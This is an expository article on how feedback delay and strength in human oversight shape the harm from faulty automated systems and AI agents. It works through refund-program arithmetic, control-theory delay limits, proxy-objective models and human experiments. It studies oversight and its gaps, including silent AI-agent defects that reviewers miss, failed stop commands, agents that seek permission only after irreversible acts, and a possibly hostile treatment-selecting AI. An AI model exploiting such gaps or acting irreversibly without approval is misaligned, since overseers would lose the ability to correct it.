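# Feedback Quality and the Size of Unintended Outcomes in Human Oversight of Automated Systems

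## What feedback from an overseer consists of

Human oversight is the supervision of a machine or program by a person, called the overseer, who can usually correct or stop it. The need arises with every automated system, meaning a machine or program that carries out actions without a person performing each one. Examples include autopilots, trading programs and AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as files, browsers or payment systems. When an automated system makes a mistake, the harm depends partly on how soon the overseer finds out and what they can then do about it.

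In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that human action is "a feedback action", in which people act, observe the result and adjust. The power to stop a machine is therefore not enough to prevent a disaster, because the person who holds it may not know when to use it. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient can have sound muscles and motor nerves but be unable to stand because no signal comes back about the position of the body. He thought this could be as great a deprivation as paralysis.

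Norbert Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed to maximize productivity. The owner may go bankrupt on a stock of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could have switched the factory off on any day of those six months, but he didn't know he needed to. Researchers now call the factory's goal a proxy objective, a measurable goal given to a system in place of everything its owner wants. The number of bottles stood in for the health of the business, but making more bottles no longer helped the business once they stopped selling.

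In Wiener's use of the sorcerer's apprentice, the delay comes between noticing the problem and stopping the machine. The boy has set a broom to carry water and can see that he is about to drown. Wiener wrote that if the boy had to look up the stopping charm in his master's library, he might drown before he found it. The machine and the person work on different time scales, so human criticism of the machine may have no effect until long after it matters. This can happen even if the machine is no cleverer than its owner, as long as it is faster. The thought experiment shows how late feedback could turn an ordinary fault into ruin, but it doesn't establish how often this happens.

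### Five steps from fault to correction

In a feedback loop, a system acts, people observe and judge the result, and their judgement changes what the system does next. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight as a loop of this kind, in which overseers monitor a system, assess the risk, decide and intervene. Dividing the loop into five steps helps show where time and accuracy are lost: the system acts, a sign of the fault appears, the overseer notices the sign, the overseer judges what it means, and a correction takes effect.

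Suppose an online shop uses a program to pay refunds. The program should refund the price each customer paid, but someone entered the wrong rule, so it refunds the full list price. Of the 200 refunds it pays each day, 50 are for goods bought at a discount. Each of those is $20 too high, so the shop loses $1,000 a day.

The delay in feedback begins with the program's first overpayment. If the program pays in large batches, much of the harm may be done before anyone could react. An incomplete log can also weaken the feedback. If it records only the amount of each refund, without the price on the receipt or the rule that produced the amount, everyone later in the loop has less information.

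A sign then has to appear, which may take a while in this case. A customer who gets too little will complain within the hour, but one who gets too much will probably keep quiet, so the first sign may be a gap in the monthly accounts, by which time the shop has lost about $30,000. Gaube and colleagues note that monitoring suffers when the relevant cues are hidden, late or scattered across systems. Here the payments are in one database and the receipts in another, and a small gap in the accounts could have several innocent explanations.

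How long a visible sign goes unread depends on the review interval, which is the time, or the number of actions, between one review and the next. Whether the overseer then notices it depends on the detection rate, the probability that one review catches a fault that is present. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when other evidence contradicts it, lowers the detection rate. People can also miss a fault while they appear to be paying attention. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw an AI agent whose work sometimes contained a silent defect. Those who missed the defect were often highly confident afterwards. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and the study treats the effect as only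 suggestive. If vigilance does fade after a single good result, it would do little to help a clerk who checks a refund log every morning.

The next part of feedback is judgement. A clerk who sees an extra $20 has to decide whether it is a typing error, a goodwill payment or the result of a faulty rule. If the rule is faulty but she takes the error for a single slip, she may reclaim the $20 and leave the rule alone, and fifty more overpayments will follow the next day. If she waits a week for the finance department to answer her query, the shop loses another $7,000, even if she then judges correctly. She can also overreact and halt every refund, including the 150 a day that are correct.

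Correction can come too late or be ineffective. Gaube and colleagues name two preconditions for it. The overseer must have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a workable intervention must exist in the situation. The clerk may understand the fault on Monday, have no permission to change the rule, and wait until Friday for the software team. She may press "stop" and find that a queue of approved payments keeps running. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and AI agents, treats these as separate problems. It places 60 of its 695 cases under "no timely intervention", where the fault is visible but nobody has a real chance to stop the action before it takes effect. In another 42, someone recognised the problem and tried to stop the agent or take over, but the attempt did not restore human control. A collection of failures can't show how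 often agents fail, but it does suggest that a stop command should be tested before anyone relies on it.

### Delay, strength and size

Feedback delay is the time from a faulty action to the moment a correction takes effect, so it includes the time taken by all five steps. Feedback strength is how reliably the overseer's feedback identifies a fault and how far it changes the system's behaviour. Feedback quality consists of both delay and strength.

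Either the speed or the strength of feedback can fail without the other. If an alarm goes off within a minute of every overpayment, but staff ignore it because it also goes off for hundreds of correct refunds, the feedback is fast but weak. An annual audit that finds the exact faulty rule and leads to its repair gives strong feedback, very late. Sometimes one makes up for the other. For example, a clerk who reclaims each day's overpayments without discovering their cause may keep the loss small for as long as she continues.

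An unintended outcome is a result of the system's actions that the people responsible did not want. Its size is how much harm it does, in people affected, money lost or time to repair, not how often such outcomes occur. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by both the likelihood of harm and its severity. In the refund case, it is clearer to count everything that results from one fault as one outcome, whose size is $1,000 if the correction takes effect after a day and $30,000 if it takes a month. If each overpayment counted separately, a quicker correction would seem to make outcomes rarer rather than smaller. Feedback after the act can't prevent the first overpayment, but it can limit later ones, and what the staff learn may make the next fault less likely.

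The value of late feedback depends largely on whether anyone can undo the act. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, give the example of bank fraud, which a bank sometimes misses in real time but still catches soon enough to reverse the transaction. But late feedback cannot recover a deleted database that has no backup. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that review after the fact is insufficient on its own for irreversible actions, such as sending emails to third parties, making payments or changing live databases, if the irreversibility leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

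### Approving, monitoring and reviewing

An overseer can approve each action before it happens, monitor the running system with the power to intervene, or review the results afterwards. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes these arrangements by what the person's contribution causes. When approval is required, the process produces nothing without the person. Under monitoring, the system runs by default, and the person can prevent or change the result. The usual scales of automation place a requirement to approve close to a short window for a veto, but the two have different effects when the overseer is absent. In a system that issues refunds, for example, those that need approval pile up, while those subject only to a veto go out unchecked.

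Reviewing afterwards, for example through daily logs or weekly audits, changes only what the system does in future. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), tutors read records of students' past chats with an AI system and gave structured feedback on its answers. Baum and Laux add that monitoring differs from this kind of review because the person can intervene before the output takes effect, however much time has passed. If the shop holds all refunds until a clerk checks the batch at six in the evening, a wrong refund may wait for hours, but the clerk can still stop it before any money leaves. When an agent asks its user for permission after it has already done something irreversible, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls this "notification rather than control".

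Approval is the only one of these arrangements in which a person reviews every action before it is taken, but this can cause approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from approving many requests, nearly all of them harmless. For agents that carry out long chains of actions, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes approval of each action as impossible and recommends human decisions at defined points that depend on the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity.

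Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) give a harder example in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour. Approving each message would defeat the purpose of having the secretary, and reviewing overall patterns would come too late to prevent harm that builds up from many small acts, none of which looks serious alone. They propose that the owner set rules, limits and conditions for escalation before the agent starts, then revise them after inspecting what it did. Some software developers already do something similar. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes four forms of oversight work, two of which take place before the agent begins: setting its limits and drafting a plan with it. This preparation determines which acts will bring a person in, but it is not yet feedback because there is no act to respond to. Revising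 the rules in light of what the agent did is feedback, delayed by at least one whole task.

### What makes an overseer effective

A person can hold any of these positions and still achieve nothing. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose four conditions that an effective overseer has to meet:

- Causal power: the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button only seems to offer this.
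- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation, including that a risk is imminent and which action would reduce it.
- Self-control: the overseer can decide on a course of action and follow it through. Someone whose job is so dull that the mind inevitably wanders does not meet this condition.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk. A racist who supervises a university admissions system could use the power to override it to do harm.

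On their account, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. Wiener's factory owner has causal power without epistemic access. An experiment on overseeing a drone, reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), suggests that people see the conditions as connected. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash. These findings concern how overseers see their role and provide little evidence of how well they perform it.

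Sterz and colleagues admit that words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" are vague, but defend the vagueness because different settings demand different levels of knowledge and power. A more serious gap for the question of harm is that they set no separate condition for time and consider it only as time pressure. A few seconds may be too few to understand a warning, and an override button that works for a split second may give no real power. But the factory owner is under no time pressure, and he may well meet all four conditions eventually, but six months too late to help.

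Manheim and Homewood use "control" and "oversight" differently, distinguishing them mainly by timing. Control is operational and happens before or during a system's operation, with the aim of preventing failures. Oversight happens after the fact or at the level of policy and governance, and aims to detect failures, remedy them or create incentives to avoid them. It can prevent a failure only by triggering some form of control. For example, if a team attacks its own system before launch and finds a flaw, it has prevented nothing until somebody changes the system. They also insist that all oversight depends on the ability to detect failures.

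Manheim and Homewood define "oversight" more narrowly than Sterz and colleagues, who include intervention while the system runs. The European Union's AI Act also takes the wider view and includes a stop button in its provisions on human oversight. The boundary between control and oversight depends on how one describes the system. Manheim and Homewood note that one can describe a production line with a human inspector at the end as a single system with a control inside it, or as a machine under outside oversight. The inspector rejects the same products after the same delay under either description, which is a good reason to track the delay rather than the label.

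### The claim and what would count against it

The claim to test is that a given fault in a given system causes a larger unintended outcome when feedback arrives later and a smaller one when feedback is stronger. Testing this fairly requires measuring strength separately from harm, for instance by the detection rate and by how much the system's behaviour changes after a correction. Otherwise "strong" would mean "whatever kept the harm small", and the claim could never be shown to be false.

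The claim could fail in several ways. People who receive the same information sooner might do no better than people who receive it later. Quick corrections might themselves cause harm, as when a clerk who gets accurate reports every minute keeps changing the rule before the last change takes effect. Most of the serious harm might happen in the system's first action, in which case the claim would hold for the remaining harm but hardly matter. Limits on what a system may do could also explain nearly all the difference in size. If the refund program can overpay by no more than $100 a day, even a month's delay costs the shop only about $3,000.

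## Mathematical models of delay, strength and harm

Suppose a fault causes a retailer's refund program to make 100 wrong payments an hour, and a clerk checks its log at fixed times. Simple arithmetic can show whether she should check often and quickly or rarely and carefully. The answer changes if the harm spreads, if she keeps missing the same kind of fault, or if her corrections arrive so late that they overshoot.

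### Average time to detection

Let T be the review interval in hours and p the detection rate. The fault starts at a random moment between two reviews, so the next review comes T/2 hours later on average. If the clerk misses the fault, she gets another chance T hours after that. When every review has the same probability p of success, whatever happened at the earlier ones, she needs 1/p reviews on average, just as a die needs six rolls on average to show a six. She waits T/2 hours for the first review and T hours for each of the remaining 1/p − 1, so

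average time to detection = T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2).

Someone then has to make the repair. If that takes R hours, and the system takes h wrong actions an hour, then

expected harm = h × [T(1/p − 1/2) + R].

With an instant repair, hourly reviews that each have a 30% chance of catching the fault let through about 283 wrong payments. Four-hourly reviews with a 90% chance let through slightly fewer, about 244. A two-hour repair adds 200 to both totals, so a faster repair could then prevent more wrong payments than switching schedules. Releasing the program to a tenth of customers at first would divide every figure by ten, because it lowers h.

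Whether better detection or more frequent review prevents more wrong payments depends on the current schedule. For the hourly reviews, doubling the detection rate to 60% prevents 167 wrong payments, while halving the interval prevents 142. For the four-hourly reviews, halving the interval would prevent 122, but even perfect detection would prevent only 44, because the fault would still run for an average of two hours before the next review.

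A clerk who reviews four times as often has about a quarter of the time for each review. Hourly reviews beat four-hourly ones only if each one catches the fault at least 34% of the time. If every minute of checking is equally likely to reveal the fault, an hourly review catches it about 44% of the time, and only 178 wrong payments get through. But if the clerk spends most of each short review opening files and remembering where she was, the rate could easily fall below 34%.

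### Harm that grows

Some faults spread. A wrong price can be copied from one database to others, or other programs can act on a corrupted record. Suppose wrong actions start at 100 an hour and the rate doubles every hour. The total reaches 144 if the fault is corrected after one hour, 2,164 after four hours and about 36,800 after eight. At a constant rate, the totals would be 100, 400 and 800. After the first few hours, each extra hour of delay slightly more than doubles the total.

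Using the average detection time in this calculation would be a mistake, because the rare faults that escape several reviews cause much of the harm. From one review to the next, the rate of harm multiplies by 2^T, while the probability that the fault is still running multiplies by 1 − p. If the product is 1 or more, the expected harm is infinite. The product is 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 for the hourly reviews and 16 × 0.1 = 1.6 for the four-hourly reviews, so neither schedule alone keeps the expected harm finite.

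A real system can't do infinite harm because it eventually runs out of money, customers or records. If an automatic limit halts the program 12 hours after the fault begins, the expected totals are about 16,700 wrong actions under the hourly reviews and 4,100 under the four-hourly ones. With the same limit and a constant rate of harm, they would be 279 and 244. About one fault in 72 gets past all twelve hourly reviews, and these faults account for about half of the expected harm under that schedule.

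Speed matters no less when harm spreads, because growth greatly increases the damage from a long review interval as well as from a low detection rate. If the clerk could keep her 90% detection rate while reviewing every hour, the expected total would fall from 4,100 to about 90.

### When reviewers miss the same faults again

The formula assumes that a fault missed at one check is as likely to be found at the next as a new fault. This is often doubtful. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants who missed an AI agent's silent defect were often highly confident afterwards, so a person who has missed a fault once may be less likely to find it on a second look.

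A reviewer who always catches 90% of fault types and never catches the rest has a detection rate of 0.9 for a new fault. With reviews every four hours, the formula predicts 244 wrong actions. In fact, she catches nine faults in ten at the first review, after two hours on average, and misses the tenth at every review. If an outside audit ends the missed faults after 30 days, the average over all faults is 7,380 wrong actions, about thirty times the prediction. Reviewing every hour would only reduce this to 7,245.

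Less extreme differences between faults also lengthen the average detection time. Suppose that a reviewer catches half of all fault types 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Her average catch rate is 50%, which would suggest a detection time of 1.5 review intervals, but the true average is just over five. Detection time depends on 1/p, so the hard faults account for most of the average. A team could test for this problem by planting known faults and counting how many of those missed at one review are caught at the next.

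A second reviewer helps only if she misses different faults from the first. Two reviewers who each catch 90% of faults will together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they miss the same faults. Automated components have the same problem. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) simulated a workflow in which two components drew on one shared source and fed their results to a third. The correlation between their errors lowered average quality by less than 1%, but quality at the final component dropped by 29% when the shared source failed. Azevedo therefore recommends correcting the source and measuring quality specifically when it fails, because the overall average hides the drop. These results come from synthetic data, though the mechanism is easy to recognise in an office where every checker relies on the same faulty report.

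### Corrections that arrive too late

So far a correction has simply ended the fault. Often, though, an overseer adjusts a system by some amount and waits to see the result. Let x(t) be the average error in a refund on day t. Each day the clerk corrects a fraction k of the error in her latest report, which is d days old. The next day's error is

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−d).

Here k measures the size of the correction, one part of feedback strength, and d is the delay in days. The error shrinks to zero only if k is between 0 and 2cos(dπ/(2d+1)). Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0*, credits this condition to earlier work by Levin and May and by Kuruklis. The upper limit on k is 2 with no delay, 1 with a one-day delay, 0.62 with a two-day delay and about 0.15 with a ten-day delay.

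Suppose refunds have been 20 dollars too high for several days when the clerk begins to correct them. The table gives the error in dollars for each day, with negative numbers for refunds that are too low.

| Day | Full correction, no delay | Full correction, one-day delay | Full correction, two-day delay | 30% correction, two-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
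| 2 | 0 | −20 | −20 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | −20 | −40 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −40 | −2.2 |
| 5 | 0 | 20 | −20 | −4.6 |
| 6 | 0 | 20 | 20 | −5.2 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 60 | −4.5 |
| 8 | 0 | −20 | 80 | −3.2 |

Suppose refunds are 20 dollars too high and a clerk subtracts the whole reported error each day. If the report is current, the first correction removes the error. With a one-day delay, the error swings between 20 and −20 dollars forever. With a two-day delay, the swings grow, and by day 8 refunds are 80 dollars too high. Every report is accurate for the day it describes, but on day 1 the error is already gone and the clerk, still reading about the original 20 dollars, subtracts them again. If she corrects only 30% of the reported error, refunds overshoot a little and then settle.

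The largest safe correction is smaller still when the correction pushes partly in the wrong direction. Matsunaga's own result covers this case for two errors at once. With a delay of one step, the limit falls from 1 to 0.68 if the direction is off by 30 degrees, and at 90 degrees no correction of any size works.

Equations of this kind also describe animal populations that respond to crowding after a time lag. One such model, with a delay of at least three steps, shows that a population can recover from small disturbances but not from large ones. *Local stability implies global stability for the 2-dimensional Ricker map (2012)* recounts how many researchers had come to believe this was impossible. The limit on k is exact for the simple equation above, but in a more complicated system it may guarantee recovery only from small errors.

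The clerk could do better by remembering the corrections she has already made. On day 1 she would know that her correction had probably removed the 20 dollars, even though the report didn't yet include it. Davison and Tonita (2005), in *Performance Limitations in Control Systems with Sensor Time Delays*, prove that a controller with a model of the system can account for its past corrections in the same way. If the system is stable without control, such a controller can follow its target as well as if there were no delay. Their problem came from radiotherapy, where image processing delays information about a tumour's position.

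However, its performance then depends on the accuracy of the model. A clerk who has misjudged the effect of her correction, for example, still has to wait two days to find out. Davison and Tonita also prove that sensitivity to errors in the model has a minimum that rises with the delay. In one of their calculations, lengthening the delay from one time step to two more than halves the range of speeds at which the designer can hold this sensitivity to 1%.

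### Errors that grow while the overseer waits

If a refund error stays the same until someone changes it, people can correct it despite any delay, provided that each correction is small enough. Small corrections may not work when an error grows by itself, because a correction that is too small never catches up. For such errors, Middleton and Miller (2007) proved in *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants* that there is an upper limit on the delay that any fixed linear rule (one whose response is proportional to the errors it has observed) can handle.

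For a single error that grows steadily at rate r, that limit is at most 2/r, as Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist (2018) explain in *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation*. An error that doubles every hour has r = 0.693 per hour, so the limit is at most about 2.9 hours. It applies to a rule that must work at every delay from zero up to the limit, such as one for an overseer who doesn't know how old her reports are.

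This limit does not apply to oversight in general. Middleton and Miller point out that rules that change over time can, in theory, cope with any delay, and an overseer can also switch the system off instead of steering it. However, the rule in their proof that comes closest to the limit is not meant for practical use, so a real controller would probably need its information in well under 2.9 hours.

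### Updating an incomplete goal

In all these models, the overseer knows what counts as an error. A system with a proxy objective, however, may do exactly what its goal requires and still cause harm. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world but can include only some of them in a robot's goal. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited. The robot keeps raising its score until it reaches the maximum, or without limit if there is no maximum.

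If the world settles into a final state, every attribute left out of the goal ends at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could gain a little more by taking resources from an omitted attribute. That minimum might still be tolerable.

Their main theorem gives the conditions under which pursuing an incomplete goal is disastrous. Utility measures how good the state of the world is for the person. For any chosen level of utility, the possible states at or above that level must form a compact set, which roughly means that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. An omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, pursuing any fixed incomplete goal eventually brings utility down to the chosen level or below, however low that level is. Compactness is also necessary for this guarantee to cover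 every incomplete goal. Diminishing returns are one reason to expect compactness, because a little more of a plentiful attribute is then worth less than the scarce attribute given up for it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, and total utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the system's goal. In the simulation, total utility rises, levels off and then falls.

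As an illustration that does not come from the paper, suppose the four attributes start at (1, 1, 7, 7), for a total of 16. The system raises the first two, which are in its goal, until all four equal 5 and the total is 20, the highest possible. It then continues to (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), where the total falls to 14.1. The system's own score rises throughout, from 2 to 10 to 14.1, so a designer who watched only that score would see steady improvement.

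Whether the website gains or loses depends on when someone reviews it. If the system covers one unit of distance along this path each day, total utility is almost 20 after a week and 14.5 after a fortnight. The last part of the path loses the most utility for the least gain in the system's score. Between (7, 7, 1, 1) and the end, the score rises by only 0.14, but total utility falls by 1.86. The loss stops there because no attribute in this example can go below zero. The unlimited losses in the theorem require attributes that can fall much further.

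Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the person review the robot at regular intervals, with a full view of what has happened so far. At each review, the person can keep the goal, change it or switch the robot off. Reviews alone are not enough, because in the worst case the robot could destroy a vast amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in its score before the first review, however soon that comes. In that case, the only safe choice is to switch the robot off at once, which yields nothing.

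Regular updates guarantee an improvement under these further conditions:

- The robot is efficient. It reduces an omitted attribute only when this frees resources for the attributes in its goal.
- At each review, the goal contains the attributes that currently matter most, measured by how much utility each adds for the resources it uses. Each of them must matter strictly more than every attribute left out. The goal must value them as the person would if everything else stayed as it is.
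- The robot moves slowly enough, relative to the review interval, to stay within the region where improving its score also improves the person's utility.

The proof also requires smooth functions and returns that never increase, and the person must remain able to change the goal. The condition on speed is the one most directly related to feedback delay. The distance the robot can cover between reviews is its speed times the interval, so halving its speed gives the same protection as reviewing it twice as often. If the recommendation system moved twice as fast, people reviewing it weekly would find the same loss they previously found when reviewing it fortnightly.

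In the illustration, revenue and engagement quality matter most at the start because there is so little of them. All four attributes matter equally at (5, 5, 5, 5). Beyond that point the original goal favours the wrong ones, so the designer has to change the goal or stop the system when it gets there. Early feedback would not help if she could see only revenue, or if she replaced one badly chosen goal with another.

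Another solution is to forbid the robot to affect anything outside its goal. Omitted attributes then cannot suffer between reviews, so every gain in the robot's score is a real gain. But at (1, 1, 7, 7) there are no spare resources, so the recommendation system could do nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining this restriction with regular updates leads to the best possible state, if each new goal contains the attributes that currently matter most and least. The designer could first let the system trade diversity against revenue until both reached 5, and then do the same with well-being and engagement quality, for a total of 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that preventing a robot from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes would be very difficult in practice.

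### Limits set in advance

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) models a designer who cannot correct an AI system after it starts. The system decides which patients receive a treatment that helps some and harms others. It may share the designer's aims or work against them, and she doesn't know which. She can set the share of patients who receive treatment and restrict how much the data reveal about who will benefit. Those data help a well-meaning system choose patients who will benefit, but a hostile system could use them to select patients the treatment will harm.

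In their worked example, the treatment would help four patients in nine. Each success counts as +1 and each failure as −1. Suppose the system may treat 400 of 900 patients and has data that could identify exactly who will benefit. At best it achieves 400 successes, and at worst 400 failures. Now suppose it may treat only 150, and the data never single out patients with less than a one-in-three chance of benefit. The best result is 150 successes, and the worst is 50 successes and 100 failures, a total of −50.

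These limits cut the worst possible loss by seven eighths without anyone having to notice a fault, but they give up more than half of the possible gain. That trade is worthwhile for a designer who cares more about the worst case than the best. Fudenberg and Liang find that such a designer should rely on the AI only for groups in which treatment is about as likely to succeed as to fail. In other groups, the designer already has a good idea of what to do, so the AI has less to add. The model assumes that the designer knows the success rate in each group and can guarantee the limits on the data, which could be hard for a new treatment or a very capable system.

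For systems that do get reviewed, Azevedo estimates how long they can run before a person has to intervene, which is called the autonomy time. Azevedo takes the quality a system can achieve, subtracts the quality it needs and an allowance for the complexity of the work, and divides the result by the rate at which quality declines. Suppose a system can get 80% of its outputs right and needs at least 50%, and the allowance for complexity is 10 percentage points. If quality then drops by one percentage point a week, the autonomy time is 20 weeks. But this is an average, and in Azevedo's model of random decline, more than half of such systems would fall below the required quality before a first review at 20 weeks.

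Azevedo also calculates how much review a weak system needs. If 55% of the system's outputs are correct and the reviewer catches 65% of the errors in the outputs she checks, she must review at least 85% of outputs to bring final quality to 80%. If there are too few reviewers to check that many, a better schedule cannot make up the difference. Azevedo supports the wider theory with synthetic simulations and one partly reconstructed workflow, so there is little evidence yet of how well these estimates would hold for a system in use.

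Azevedo finds that good correction can hide how often a system errs, an effect he calls masking. A system that gets two thirds of its outputs right appears to get 90% right when a reviewer fixes 70% of its errors. If its accuracy before correction then drops from 67% to 50%, its corrected accuracy drops only from 90% to 85%. The reviewer has prevented most of the harm, but anyone who judges the system by its corrected results will see less than a third of the decline. Azevedo therefore argues that decisions about how much autonomy to allow should rest on the record of outputs before correction. A clerk who reclaims every overpayment should also record each one, or the shop may trust the refund program with larger payments just as the program is getting worse.

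## Experiments on controlling a process with delayed feedback

In the equations, a clerk who works from old reports can avoid overshooting by making small corrections or remembering the ones she has already made. To test whether people use either strategy, researchers had them manage a simulated warehouse, fight a simulated forest fire or operate a remote-controlled arm, and delayed the effects of their actions. Delay usually made people perform worse, though one experiment found almost no harm. In some tasks, people worked around the delay without advice.

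### Keeping a stock at its target

Diehl (1989), in *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, asked students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to manage a simulated inventory for 30 rounds. Sales varied at random, and students could change the production rate in each round. Changing production cost money, and so did letting the inventory drift from its target.

Production had a side effect on sales. At the strongest positive setting, ten extra units of production raised sales by six, so the inventory grew by four; at the strongest negative setting, the same increase cut sales by six, so the inventory grew by sixteen. The side effect came immediately or after two or four rounds, and Diehl told the students its size and delay before each game. Diehl calls this size the strength of the feedback, but it is a property of the process, not of how well an overseer finds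 faults.

Nine students played all 13 versions. The table gives their average scores, adjusted for practice. A score of 1 means the lowest possible cost, and 0.5 means roughly twice that.

| Delay of the side effect | Strong negative (−0.6) | Weak negative (−0.3) | None | Weak positive (+0.3) | Strong positive (+0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Two rounds | 0.45 | 0.67 | – | 0.57 | 0.53 |
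| Four rounds | 0.44 | 0.55 | – | 0.66 | 0.49 |

Students averaged 0.70 with no side effect, 0.61 with a weak one and 0.48 with a strong one. Delay made almost no difference. In the games with a side effect, the average was 0.55 with no delay, 0.55 with a two-round delay and 0.53 with a four-round delay.

This result is weak evidence against the claim that later feedback does more harm. Only the side effect was delayed. A change in production still reached the inventory at once, so the students could see most of what they had done. With nine students, Diehl could also have missed a moderate effect. Finally, the score compares each student with the best possible play under the same delay, so if a delay makes even the best play more expensive, a student can keep the same score and lose more money.

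A few games went far worse than average. The cost was over 100 times the minimum in 4 of the 117 games, while in 41% of games it was no more than 50% above the minimum.

Diehl and Sterman (1995) later returned to delays and side effects in *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making*. Özgün and Barlas (2012), in *Effects of Delay, Nonlinearity and Feedback on the Overall Complexity*, cite that work among several studies in which people did worse with a delay, and they found the same in their own experiment. They asked 24 engineering students to bring a stock of T-shirts to 200 units and keep it there for 40 simulated days. For eight students, changes in production took between 2 and 11 days to take effect, and these students knew about the delay but not its length. Another eight had no delay but a side effect of varying strength, and the last eight had machinery that responded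 unevenly to their decisions.

Only the delay made control worse. Players with a delay did far worse than in a final game without one (p = 0.00002), and probably worse than in their first game without one (p = 0.08). Because players gained practice with each game, the first comparison exaggerates the effect of the delay and the second understates it. Özgün and Barlas subtracted the error that even a perfect player could not have avoided, so the scores measure only the harm added by players' own mistakes.

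The length of the delay mattered most when nothing happened for days and then the whole change arrived at once. It mattered less when part of each change took effect immediately, presumably because players could see their decision working.

In a typical game with a delay, the stock began to rise and the player cut production to the minimum. The cuts had no effect at first, so the player kept production there. By the time they took effect, the player had cut too much, and the stock fell well below the target. One player wrote, "When delays were long, I kept the production at the extremes." In the equations, however, a longer delay calls for smaller corrections.

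Diehl delayed a side effect and told people about it, while Özgün and Barlas delayed the correction and kept its timing secret. Either difference could explain why delay did harm in only one of the experiments. Neither experiment varied the two separately, so it is hard to tell how much knowing the delay would by itself help an overseer.

Practice helped in both experiments, but what people learned under a delay did not carry over well. In the study by Özgün and Barlas, players who had practised with side effects or uneven machinery did better in the final simple game than in the first one, but players who had practised with delays did not. *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets* reports that participants improved on average over repeated games, but that experience did not reduce the extra harm from complex feedback.

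### Forgetting corrections already made

The Beer Distribution Game, which MIT developed for teaching management, shows in more detail what goes wrong. Four players run a supply chain as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week, they ship beer to the customer below them and order more from the supplier above. New beer takes at least three or four weeks to arrive. Each week, a case in stock costs 50 cents and a case owed to a customer costs a dollar. The players are not allowed to talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what the public buys. The public buys four cases a week until week 5, then eight for the rest of the game.

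Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, analysed 11 of these games, played by 44 students and executives. The average team's costs were ten times what they would have been under a simple ordering rule using the same limited information. Demand had risen once, by four cases, but factory orders climbed from 4 cases a week to an average peak of 32. Players typically ran out of beer and accumulated many unfilled orders, then had far too much beer a few weeks later.

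Sterman compares the players to a diner who orders another meal every time the waiter passes because he is still hungry. Sterman used each player's orders to estimate how much of the beer already on its way the player had taken into account. The best policy was to count all of it, but players counted about a third on average, and only five of the 44 counted more than two thirds.

Two players who ran factories with the same delay show how much the handling of that delay matters. The first player ordered about two thirds of the shortage each week and ignored everything already on order. The first delivery took three weeks to arrive, and by then the player had ordered roughly twice what was needed. The factory's orders peaked at 50 cases a week, although the distributor never ordered more than 20, and the factory ended up with 69 cases in stock. The second player faced a larger surge, with the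 distributor's orders reaching 50 cases a week. This player counted all the beer on order, corrected about a third of the shortage each week, and began to cut orders before the shortage peaked. The second factory's orders rose less than the distributor's did.

The players who ignored their outstanding orders had still written them down each week. Sterman suggests that stock is more noticeable than beer on its way. Stock also costs money, while beer costs nothing until it arrives. A log of past corrections may therefore do little to help an overseer who still looks only at the latest error.

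Most players also misjudged the cause of the problem and blamed somebody else, even though their reports about their own stock were accurate. When Sterman's team asked them to draw what the public had bought, most drew demand rising to between 12 and 40 cases a week and then collapsing. Many were shocked to learn that it had been flat since week 5. People who believe that demand rose and collapsed will ask for better forecasts, but even a perfect forecast would not stop them from ordering the same beer twice.

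The experiment can't show how much of the tenfold cost came from delay, because every game had a delay and players also had to cope with one another and with unknown demand. The average cost may be slightly too low, because Sterman excluded games with serious bookkeeping errors, and those games tended to be the most expensive.

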